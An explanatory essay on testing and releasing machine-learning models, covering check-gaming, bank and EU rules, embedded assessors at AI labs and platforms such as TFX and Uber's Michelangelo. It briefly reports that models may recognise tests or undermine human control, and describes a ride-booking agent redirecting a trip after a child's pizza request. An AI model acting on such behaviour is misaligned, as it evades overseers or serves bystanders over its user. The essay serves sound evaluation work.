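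Developers who know the checks in advance can build a model to pass them. RISED's four gates set no minimum AUC, because Bellibatlu and colleagues intend RISED to supplement the usual accuracy test. Suppose a developer's model gives every patient a risk of 5%, adjusted very slightly by bed number. With a reference threshold of 50%, changing the medical inputs would never flip a decision, and neither would moving the threshold to any value from 10% upwards. The AUC would be about 0.5 in every group, so there would be no gap between groups. On a large enough test set, this model would pass all four gates.

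Honest developers can also end up fitting a model to its tests. When a model fails on changes to the inputs, Bellibatlu and colleagues suggest retraining it on examples of the most damaging change and then running all the checks again. That is sensible engineering, but repeating the checks on the same patients and changes makes the results less reliable, as with any reused test set. The hospital can guard against this by withholding some patients' data and some kinds of change from the supplier, and using them only for the final decision.

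### Who challenges a bank's models

As Bellibatlu and colleagues point out, a failed check stops a release only if the organisation treats it as binding. US bank regulators have published advice on organising such decisions since 2011, when they issued SR 11-7. SR 26-2 replaced it in April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps SR 11-7's three parts of validation: conceptual soundness, outcomes analysis and ongoing monitoring.

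A review of conceptual soundness, which covers the model's design, assumptions and choice of data, can reveal problems that an analysis of outcomes can't. For example, a reviewer who asks where a bank's data came from will notice that the data leaves out applicants the bank refused.

The guidance also calls for "effective challenge", which means critical analysis by people with enough expertise to find faults, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the organisation to get changes made. Standing is easy to neglect. OpenAI's expert testers noticed that the GPT-4o update was slightly off, but they had too little influence to stop it.

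SR 26-2 leaves banks a good deal of freedom. It treats the rigour of a review as more important than where the reviewers sit in the organisation, and it expects more work on models that affect large portfolios or serve important purposes. A bank with an urgent need can use a model before validating it, if it takes precautions such as limiting the model's use. When a supplier keeps its code secret, the bank should still learn how the model works and compare its output with actual outcomes.

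The guidance is not itself enforceable. The regulators that issued it jointly, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the Federal Reserve and a third agency, say they won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it, although they can still act if poor management of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. They expect it to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It excludes generative AI, such as chat models, and AI agents, on the grounds that they are new and changing quickly, so it covers a formula that scores loan applicants but not a chat model that advises them. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) says the regulators plan to ask for information on how banks use generative AI and AI agents, but gives no date.

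### Duties under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires suppliers of "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to test them before sale against metrics and thresholds defined in advance. The systems must reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness, and suppliers must state the accuracy in the instructions. The data used for training, tuning (which the Act calls "validation") and testing must be relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible. Suppliers must also look for biases that could harm people or lead to unlawful discrimination.

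These duties don't apply yet. According to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*, they start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and on 2 August 2028 for systems built into other products. The European Commission's examples include employment, education and biometrics for the earlier date, and toys and lifts for the later one. The law that set these dates has been in force since 27 July 2026 (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

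Late technical standards are one reason for the delay. The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) says these standards are meant to give suppliers technical solutions for meeting their obligations. The Act itself contains no figure for sufficient accuracy or an acceptable gap between groups, so suppliers face the same problem as the designers of RISED. For most stand-alone uses, including recruitment, the supplier also judges its own compliance.

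The amendment removes one obstacle to bias checks. The original Act let suppliers of high-risk systems process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, and with strict safeguards. The amendment extends this permission to organisations that use such systems and to suppliers and users of other AI systems. The wider permission may matter more in practice than a stricter limit, because many of New York's hiring audits were weak when nobody knew the applicants' race or sex.

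### Assessors inside AI companies

Neither the banking guidance nor the EU's high-risk duties settle who should judge a new general-purpose chat model. In late 2026, two leading developers began letting outside assessors work inside their companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reports that the company has given employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI. Anthropic wants assessors to understand its systems about as well as it does, and says they shouldn't own shares in the company they assess.

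A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR and three other organisations: Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe their own terms:

| Assessor | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people with employee-like access | METR publishes its risk assessments; Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto a report |
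| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, studying whether models try to undermine human control of them or their successors | Public reports, with the right to explain the limits on its work; OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Staff on site for six weeks, reviewing the company's alignment tests | Findings for the company and the public, under the same OpenAI rules |

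OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the programme appears much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that it falls short of the promise but considers the assessors credible and their investigations valuable. Apollo's right to describe its own limits matters because readers need to know what an assessor couldn't examine before they can interpret a report of no problems.

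### Independence and inside knowledge

The argument for letting assessors work inside a company is that testing a finished model from outside comes too late and covers too little. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) says that such tests could not have caught the break-in at Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. It adds that many risks depend on a company's own controls, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model, and that models may recognise when they are being tested.

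People who work alongside a company's staff may become reluctant to criticise them. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, concludes that METR is not. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges thinks the rules for financial auditors would probably force METR to withdraw. Gyges also considers METR too small for the job, and notes that Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it grants. Anthropic compares its arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside banks, but a bank can't remove its examiners.

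Gyges is right about authority, but METR has already produced information that outsiders could not have obtained. In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the private version of the report expressed less certainty, with a central estimate just below two and a higher figure described as plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Under the interval rule, an estimate that close to the limit would be inconclusive, but the public version presented it as below the limit. Brinsa complains that the public still can't see most of the evidence.

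An earlier review had also led to revisions. METR (2026) assessed the part of a February report in which Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from AI automating its research was low. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report as the updated review anticipated. It published both versions of the review and explained the differences.

A fault becomes public only if an assessor finds it and publishes it. Suppose an assessor inside the company finds 80% of serious faults but, because of redactions or reluctance, publishes only half of the ones it finds, while an outside assessor finds 30% and publishes them all. The insider then reveals 40% of serious faults and the outsider 30%. If they find and publish faults independently of each other, together they reveal 1 − 0.6 × 0.7 = 58%, which is a good reason to have both. Terms that the company can't revoke would make it easier for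 the insider to publish. If they raised the share it publishes from half to three quarters, the insider alone would reveal 60%.

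## One platform from data collection to maintenance

A release decision applies to one version of a model, and versions are soon replaced. Hospitals retrain risk scores as their patients change, and Uber retrains many of its models every day or week. Large companies repeat the checks on each new version with a machine-learning platform, which is shared software for collecting data and for training, testing, deploying and monitoring models.

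Suppose the hospital retrains its risk model on newer records, and version 2 is due to replace version 1. On a full platform it would pass through nine stages:

| Stage | What the platform records | What it compares | A fault it can catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data check | Statistics for every input | New records with the expected values | Blood sugar in a different unit |
| Transformation | The code that prepares inputs | Inputs as prepared for training and on the ward | Gaps filled in two different ways |
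| Training report | Data, code, settings and scores | This training run with the last one | A run that stopped halfway |
| Release gate | Every result and its limit | Version 2 with fixed limits and with version 1 | A large drop in recall |
| Shadow test | Both versions' outputs for live patients | The two sets of outputs | An input that never arrives on the ward |
| Canary release | Which version scored which patient | Wards using version 2 with the rest | Twice as many flags as nurses can handle |
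| Monitoring | Live inputs, scores and later outcomes | This month with a reference period | A new illness that the model misses |
| Rollback | When and why version 1 came back | Results before and after the switch | A fault that version 2 did not cause |
| Retraining | The new data and the starting model | Version 3 with version 2 | A model that has become too old |

### Checking the data

Data validation, another sense of the word, means checking data against stated expectations before a model learns from them or scores them. *TFX* (Baylor, Breck and colleagues, 2017) describes how Google's platform of that name does this. Engineers keep a schema, which lists the inputs that should be present, their types, how often they may be missing and the values they can take. The hospital's schema might require a pulse in at least 95% of records and a blood sugar between 20 and 1,000 milligrams per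 decilitre. If a new laboratory machine reports in millimoles per litre, a normal reading of 99 arrives as 5.5, and the platform raises an alarm before training begins.

Some alarms reflect a real change, such as when the hospital opens a ward that isn't yet on the schema's list. TFX therefore suggests a schema change with each alarm, and an engineer decides whether to accept the change or repair the data. Baylor and colleagues kept the messages simple, such as "value out of range", because they had found that engineers switch off checks that they can't understand or that are often wrong.

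A schema catches impossible values much more easily than plausible wrong ones. Readings from a monitor that records every pulse five beats too high would pass the schema check. Leaked answers would pass too, and Baylor and colleagues warn that such leaks can also get a bad model through its tests.

### Training-serving skew

Before a model uses a record, code usually fills gaps, converts units and turns words into numbers. Developers often write this code twice, once for training on large files and once for fast answers in live use. A difference between the inputs a model gets in training and those it gets in live use is called training-serving skew.

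Suppose the hospital's training code fills in a missing blood pressure with 120, and the live code fills it in with 0. If the weight on blood pressure is −0.03, the live code raises the sum s by 0.03 × 120 = 3.6, and a patient whose risk should be 5% gets 66%. The test score doesn't reflect this error, because the test patients' records were processed by the training code.

TFX prevents this error by exporting the transformations as part of the trained model, so that training and live use run the same code. Uber's platform, Michelangelo, also bundles them with the model. *From Predictive to Generative* (Wang, Wang and Chen, 2024) says this "eliminates a source of" skew. Skew can still arise in other ways, such as when an input value is missing in live use.

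Google found a fault of this other kind in its app store, Google Play, where a model ranks the apps to recommend. Engineers compared live logs with training data from the same day and discovered that a few inputs were always present in training and always missing from the logs. In an experiment on live visitors, correcting this mismatch alone raised the installation rate on the store's main page by 2%.

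*The ML Test Score*, by Breck, Cai and colleagues, recommends a stricter comparison when live inputs later become training data. If the platform attaches an identifier to each live case, engineers can look up the same case in the training file, where every value should match exactly. Comparing averages and shares of missing values is easier, but it can miss errors that cancel out.

### The training report and the gate

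Every training run at Uber produces a report in a standard format, with statistics on the data, a ranking of the inputs by importance and the test results. Everyone who reviews a model for release works from this report, according to *Raising the Bar on ML Model Deployment Safety*, which Uber engineers published in October 2025.

The report is more useful if someone can repeat the run. Breck and colleagues point out that when training is exactly repeatable, engineers can check a code cleanup by training a model before and after it and confirming that the two models are identical. Fixing the random seed is often not enough to make training repeatable, because parallel processors may handle the data in a different order each time.

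At the release gate, TFX applies a two-part test of whether a model is "good":

- It must be safe to serve. It has to load without crashing, cope with malformed inputs and stay within limits on memory and computing power.
- It must predict well enough. The platform compares its quality with a fixed threshold and with a baseline, such as the model now in use.

If the model fails either part, the platform keeps it out of use and alerts the team. The first part catches problems that no accuracy check would find. Google had trained models with a newer version of a software library than its live servers had, and the servers couldn't run them. Breck and colleagues advise also applying the second part to separate groups of cases, for example by requiring that the error in each country be below 5% and have risen by less than one point since the last release.

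### Shadow tests

In a shadow test, version 2 scores the same live patients as version 1, but nurses see only version 1's flags. The test can reveal missing inputs, slow responses or a surprising number of flags within a day or so.

Measuring accuracy takes longer. A hospital with 50,000 admissions a year sees about 1,900 patients in two weeks, of whom about 96 will fall ill. With so few cases, the margin of error on recall is about nine percentage points either way.

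The comparison is also unfair to the old version, because nurses act on its flags. Take 10,000 patients, 500 of whom would fall ill under the ward's usual care. Both versions identify 320 of them, version 1 alone identifies 30, and version 2 alone identifies 40. Version 2 therefore leads by ten. Now suppose nurses prevent 40% of the illnesses that version 1 flags:

| | Without a response to flags | As recorded in the shadow test |
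|---|---|---|
| Both versions find | 320 | 192 |
| Only version 1 finds | 30 | 18 |
| Only version 2 finds | 40 | 40 |
| Version 2's lead | 10 | 22 |

Version 2's lead has more than doubled because some of version 1's successes now look like false alarms, while all of version 2's still count as successes. Even a new version that was slightly worse than the old one could appear better. Hiding some of version 1's flags at random would remove this distortion, but doing so is ethically difficult.

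### Canary releases and rollback

A canary release lets the new version affect a small share of real cases first, with a way to withdraw it. This limits how many people a bad version can harm. Unlike a shadow test, a canary release can also reveal how people respond to the new version. (Baylor and colleagues use "canary" for the check that a model is safe to serve.)

The method suits companies with heavy traffic. Michelangelo makes up to 15 million predictions a second for about 400 uses. If the predictions were spread evenly across those uses, 1% of the traffic for one use would be 375 predictions a second, and a fault that affects one prediction in a million would appear about every 45 minutes. The hospital admits 137 patients a day. If version 2 scored 5% of them, a fault that affects one patient in a thousand would take almost five months to appear, on average. A hospital can still use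 a canary release to check whether nurses can cope with the flags, but it needs other ways to find rare faults.

Breck and colleagues advise practising rollback, the return to an earlier version, when nothing is wrong, because a team that first tries it in an emergency may find that it doesn't work. Uber's platform rolls back automatically if error rates, response times or processor use exceed set limits during a release. Because these limits would probably not detect a model that promptly returns wrong risk estimates, as they would one that crashes or slows down, Uber also monitors the quality of predictions.

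Rollback fixes a problem only if the new version caused it. If the laboratory has changed its units, version 1 gets the same wrong values as version 2, so switching back doesn't help. Even when rollback restores last week's scores, it doesn't undo actions already taken, such as a night of needless tests.

### Drift and retraining

Drift is change over time in a deployed model's inputs, its outputs, or the relation between inputs and outcomes. Uber's monitoring system, Hue, compares live inputs with those from training, testing or an earlier period of use, and can do this separately for each region. It also tracks the calibration of the model's scores and, like the population stability index, their distribution.

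The platform can measure the first two kinds of drift immediately, but measuring the third requires outcomes. Breck and colleagues distinguish tasks by how soon outcomes are known. An advertiser, for example, knows almost immediately whether someone clicked. When the wait is long, Breck and colleagues suggest paying people to label a sample of live cases.

Teams also have to decide how often to retrain. Breck and colleagues recommend a small experiment comparing models of different ages to measure how quickly quality falls. The hospital could do this without risk to patients by running last year's model and the one before it as shadow tests on this month's admissions.

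Version 3 has to start again at the first stage, though it may not be entirely new. Training Google Play's model from scratch can take several days, so Google starts each version with some of the previous version's parameters. This keeps the recommendations up to date. But a fault in those parameters could carry over, so the record for each version has to include the model it started from.

### From an alarm back to its cause

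Suppose that in June the share of flagged patients on one ward halves. The platform has recorded which model version produced each score, and which data and code produced each version. An engineer traces the scores to version 2, then to its training data, then to the program that imported the data, and finds that the program has entered 60 for every missing pulse since January. The schema check passed these entries because 60 is a normal pulse.

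The engineer can then follow the records in the other direction and list everything else that used the same import, which might include a model that predicts how many beds the hospital will need. *Towards ML Engineering* (Katsiapis, 2020), a history of Google's platforms, compares such records to a stack trace, the list of steps a program was carrying out when it crashed. A model may fail months after the mistake that caused it and several programs away, whereas ordinary software often fails close to the mistake. The cause may be the model's code, its training data or the data it receives in use, so engineers need the versions of the training code and the software around it, as well as the data, to explain the failure.

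Uber's experience before it rebuilt Michelangelo is the best argument for having one platform instead of several good tools. Its teams had made separate tools for writing models, running them and organising the work. Wang and colleagues report that code and settings were scattered across many places, changes often went unreviewed, and many teams measured only how well a model performed on stored data. As a result, some outdated models stayed in use without anyone noticing.

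These records show which data went into a model, but not whether the data were correct. Someone still has to notice signs of error, such as too many patients having a pulse of exactly 60.

### Checks that nobody switched on

When Google's engineers first built TFX's model validation, no product team asked for it, and few turned it on after hearing what it did. It had obvious drawbacks. It required extra setup and computing power, didn't make models more accurate, and could leave an old model in place when a new one failed the checks. Teams became eager to use it after a production fault that it would have prevented. Baylor and colleagues therefore planned a version that needed no setup and was on by default.

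*The ML Test Score*, also from Google, lists 28 tests meant to show teams what work is missing, with seven each for data, models, infrastructure and monitoring. A team gets half a point for running a test by hand and recording the result, and a full point for automating it. The final score is the lowest of the four group totals. A team with totals of 7, 7, 7 and 0 would average 5.25, in the top band, but its final score is 0, which Breck and colleagues describe as closer to a research project than a finished product.

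Interviews with 36 Google teams showed that no test was used by more than 80% of them. Comparing training and live inputs was "perhaps the most important and least implemented" test, although skew between them had caused faults for many teams. Canary releases were common where the release software made them easy. One team without such software had tried one once and said it would never do so again.

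A hypothetical team using TFX with its standard recommendations would score between two and three points, which counts as "reasonably tested". This suggests that making tests easy to run matters more than persuading teams to run them. The score bands have a weaker basis, because Breck and colleagues didn't check whether teams with high scores had fewer failures. They set the bands by looking at systems inside Google and found that the bands matched people's general impressions.

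Some newer platforms still leave the choice to their users. *RecSys Factory* (2026) describes a platform for building recommendation systems with AI agents. The platform has data checks, tests and code review, but the paper describes these as "team conventions" that the platform makes easy to follow, not as hard gates. Google's experience gives some reason to doubt that busy teams will keep following such conventions.

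### Uber's Michelangelo

Uber launched Michelangelo in 2016. By October 2025 it supported over 400 active uses, such as estimating arrival times and detecting fraud, and ran more than 20,000 training jobs a month. Every model gets data checks, system monitoring and a gradual release with automatic rollback. Teams can add more demanding tests of their own.

Over 75% of critical online uses had shadow tests, and Uber planned to reach 100% by the end of 2025. To encourage teams, it also combined four measures of coverage into one safety score:

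- the share of models in use that a team has evaluated on stored data in the past 30 days
- the share of releases that went through a shadow test
- the share of the code that has automated tests
- the share of models in use with performance monitoring and alarms.

All four measure whether checks took place. A program that gives every hospital patient a risk of 5% could get full marks, since a team can evaluate it monthly, run it in a shadow test, test its code and monitor it. Uber uses a separate Model Excellence Score for accuracy and drift.

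The shadow-test figure also includes tests that vary widely in depth. In one mode, teams write their own comparisons. The automatic mode mainly checked for drift in predictions, so it could pass a model that gave the right number of high scores to the wrong people. Teams that run their own experiments also get full credit. The 75% figure is good evidence that most critical models were run on live inputs before anyone relied on them, but it is much weaker evidence of what the tests would have caught.

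### Platforms for language models and agents

Newer platforms extend the same stages to language models and agents, which have more parts that can change. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) notes that the supplier may release a new version of the model, the organisation using it may edit the prompts, and the documents the model uses may change. A record of the model alone would not capture most of these changes. The paper recommends shadow tests for high-risk uses, and limited releases with stopping rules that the team sets in advance. According to *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), the digital bank Nubank also numbers the versions of its prompts, keeps a separate baseline for each model and releases changes gradually.

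Agents also need different alerts. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) suggests monitoring which tools an agent calls and how often, and rolling back if the pattern becomes abnormal or private data leaks. It also says the logs need protection, because a full record of an agent's work may contain everything its users told it. Agents can also overload their servers. *Validation-driven Deployment of LLM Inference Platforms for Agentic Workloads* (2026) describes replaying recorded requests at increasing volume to find when this happens, and checking that traffic from agents doesn't crowd out traffic from people. No recording fully matches live traffic, so measurement has to continue after release.

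Several large companies now offer or run such platforms. In June, Microsoft (2026) described tools that record an agent's steps, test it before release, monitor it in use and turn its live behaviour into new tests. Slides in Geospatial World's *Geospatial AI at Scale* (2026) show that Michelangelo now has an agent registry and evaluators for language models and agents. Google's *Agent and model evaluations in Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform are now GA* describes a shared library of metrics that run unchanged on test cases and live traffic.

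Live scores can fall because users have started asking for harder things, so Google is only partly right that, with consistent scoring, a decline points to a problem with the agent rather than the measurement. A steady score doesn't prove that the agent is working well either, since many of these metrics rely on a language model as the grader. Girme, Miller and colleagues, drawing on their work at Airbnb, warn in *Eval-driven development* that this "introduces its own potential failure modes". Google also says that an agent can pass a whole set of tests and still drift within a week of launch, when it receives requests that nobody wrote a test for.

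A registry can enforce rules about which agents may go into use, but the value of those rules depends on the quality of the tests. In *Registry-Governed Agent Lifecycle* (2026), a new agent starts as a draft that nobody can use, and has to pass evaluation before the registry publishes it. Another rule flags published agents that haven't been evaluated in the past seven days. In a trial with six agents, four were published. The other two passed the minimum gates but stayed unpublished because they were less helpful in longer conversations. The first evaluation gave each agent just five prompts. An agent that handled all five correctly could still fail on up to 45% of similar requests, since an agent with that failure rate would pass all five about 5% of the time (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). Repeating the same five prompts every week would hardly reduce that uncertainty.

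### The pizza order

Uber's agent platform shows both the benefits of defaults and the limits of tests. ZenML's *Scaling Agent Evaluation from Afterthought to Default Practice* (2026), a summary of a talk by the team, reports that Uber's developers had good evaluation tools but seldom used them well. Many kept only an agent's inputs and outputs, so they couldn't reconstruct what it had done in between. Before a launch, teams asked whether the agent had reached 90%, and often built test sets to produce that figure. Others relied on old test sets, which can be worse than none because they give false confidence.

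The platform team made recording automatic from an agent's first deployment. The platform also generates a first set of evaluations for each agent and sends the results to the chat channels the agent's developers already use.

One of the agents, which books rides by voice, scored over 95% on stored tests, according to ZenML's *Building an Evaluation-First Culture for Enterprise Agent Platform* (2026). Then, while a customer was booking a ride to the airport, a child in the background asked for pizza, and the agent began to redirect the trip to a pizza restaurant. The test set contained nothing like this. The problem came to light when conversations grew from four or five turns to between 15 and 20, which triggered an alarm. The team changed the agent so that it ignores talk unrelated to the booking. A conversation designer, rather than an engineer, handled the problem and now updates the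 tests every week.

The alarm worked because this fault made conversations longer. An agent that misheard an address and quickly booked the wrong ride would have made them shorter, and the alarm would not have gone off.

### Whether one platform is enough

Uber calls its safeguards an "end-to-end safety net". A net of this kind has some gaps that more coverage can't close.

One weakness of a shared platform is that when training and live use run the same transformation code, comparing their outputs no longer reveals a bug in that code. Breck and colleagues warn that such bugs may be "almost impossible to detect" once they affect both the training data and the test data. Shared labels have the same weakness. If every model in the hospital takes its definition of sepsis from one table, a mistake in the table affects all the models and the test set, so comparing them won't reveal it.

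The risk of sharing one definition across models depends on how carefully that definition is made. Suppose 20 teams each define sepsis separately, and each has a 5% chance of getting it badly wrong. On average, one model will be wrong. If the teams share a definition that is no better, the average is still one, but there is a 5% chance that all 20 models are wrong together. If sharing lets specialists review the definition and cuts the chance of error to 1%, the average falls to 0.2. In that case, the hospital should share the definition and keep a second, independent measure of illness to test it against.

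False alarms are another problem. A platform that checks 30 inputs a day, with a 1% chance of a false alarm on each, produces about 110 false alarms a year for one model. If four real faults a year also set off alarms, only about one alarm in 28 is real, and staff will learn to ignore the alarms. Baylor and colleagues found that loose limits caught most of the bugs they knew about, because most of those bugs caused dramatic changes. But they acknowledge a strong selection bias, since they may never have noticed subtler faults.

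Even a well-run platform can't measure a deployed model's accuracy until the outcomes are known. Uber knows how long a trip took as soon as it ends, but a bank might wait a year to see which borrowers default. If it retrains its lending model every month, it will have replaced the model 12 times before it learns how well the first one predicted defaults. Until then, it can monitor only the model's inputs and scores.

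People may also check less when they think someone else will do it. Several of the teams that Breck and colleagues interviewed assumed that the larger service supplying their data would notice any errors, while others relied on the larger service using their predictions. But the supplier may have different requirements for the data, and a small system's errors can go unnoticed among a large system's results.

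Another team was sure its speech system couldn't be biased because "we just get vectors of numbers". The interviewers asked whether the team had tested the system on African American Vernacular English. After a long pause, the team agreed it had something to look into. A platform could have run such a test automatically, but only after a person had thought of it, so passing a platform's checks doesn't replace effective challenge.

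The platforms' builders reply that the realistic alternative is usually no check at all. Suppose a careful, custom-built check catches 80% of faults but only a quarter of teams build one, while a cruder default check catches 40% and runs for every team. Across all teams, the custom checks catch 20% of faults and the default catches 40%. Google's and Uber's experience supports the assumption that many teams won't set up checks themselves. When every model gets the same report, a reviewer can also compare models and notice what is missing.

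This seems a convincing case for having one platform, though it doesn't show that one platform is enough. The faults in the nine-stage table are mostly mismatches, which computers are good at finding. The hospital still has to decide whether the label means illness, whether the limits suit its patients and whether the flags are useful.

### Updating a medical device without a new approval

A hospital can retrain its own model whenever its rules allow, but a company that sells one as a medical device in the United States may need to apply to the FDA again before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. If a model improves with new data, applying again for each retraining could keep an outdated version in use for months.

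A predetermined change control plan avoids this. The manufacturer describes its future changes in the original application, and if the FDA authorises the plan, it can make those changes later without applying again. The current guidance, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), asks for three things. Innolitics' *2024 FDA Guidance* (2024), a transcript of the previous version, gives their names:

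- The Description of Modifications lists the specific changes the manufacturer plans to make.
- The Modification Protocol sets out how it will develop, test and introduce each change, including the results that a new version must achieve.
- The Impact Assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the manufacturer will reduce the risks.

For the hospital's model, the first part might allow yearly retraining on new patients with the same 30 inputs. The second might require testing on patients from hospitals that supplied no training data, with the whole 95% interval for recall above 68%. Adding a 31st input would fall outside the plan, so the supplier would generally have to apply again if the change could affect safety or effectiveness.

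The guidance is advisory, but the exemption has been law since December 2022. The law also lets the FDA require a manufacturer to notify people if a device doesn't work as intended under its plan. Plans can cover updates that software makes automatically, in which case the protocol has to determine whether each update is released, without a person checking it. A company that wants clearance because its product is equivalent to an existing device has to compare it with the version the FDA reviewed, before any changes under the plan.

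Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a scarring lung disease, has already had an update of this kind. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* reports that the new version had to meet the same limits as the original for recall and for correctly clearing healthy patients. The manufacturer also had to show that it was not meaningfully worse than the old version for subgroups of patients. No patient could appear in both the training and the test data.

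Such plans are still uncommon. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found them in 28 of the 168 AI devices the agency authorised in 2024, or about 17%. More than half of those 28 devices were in radiology.

The plan's protocol requires each new version of the model to pass its own test, so the FDA doesn't need to trust the training procedure, which is much harder to certify than a single model. Reusing the same test patients every year would make the test less reliable, so the supplier needs new test patients as well as new training data for its updates.
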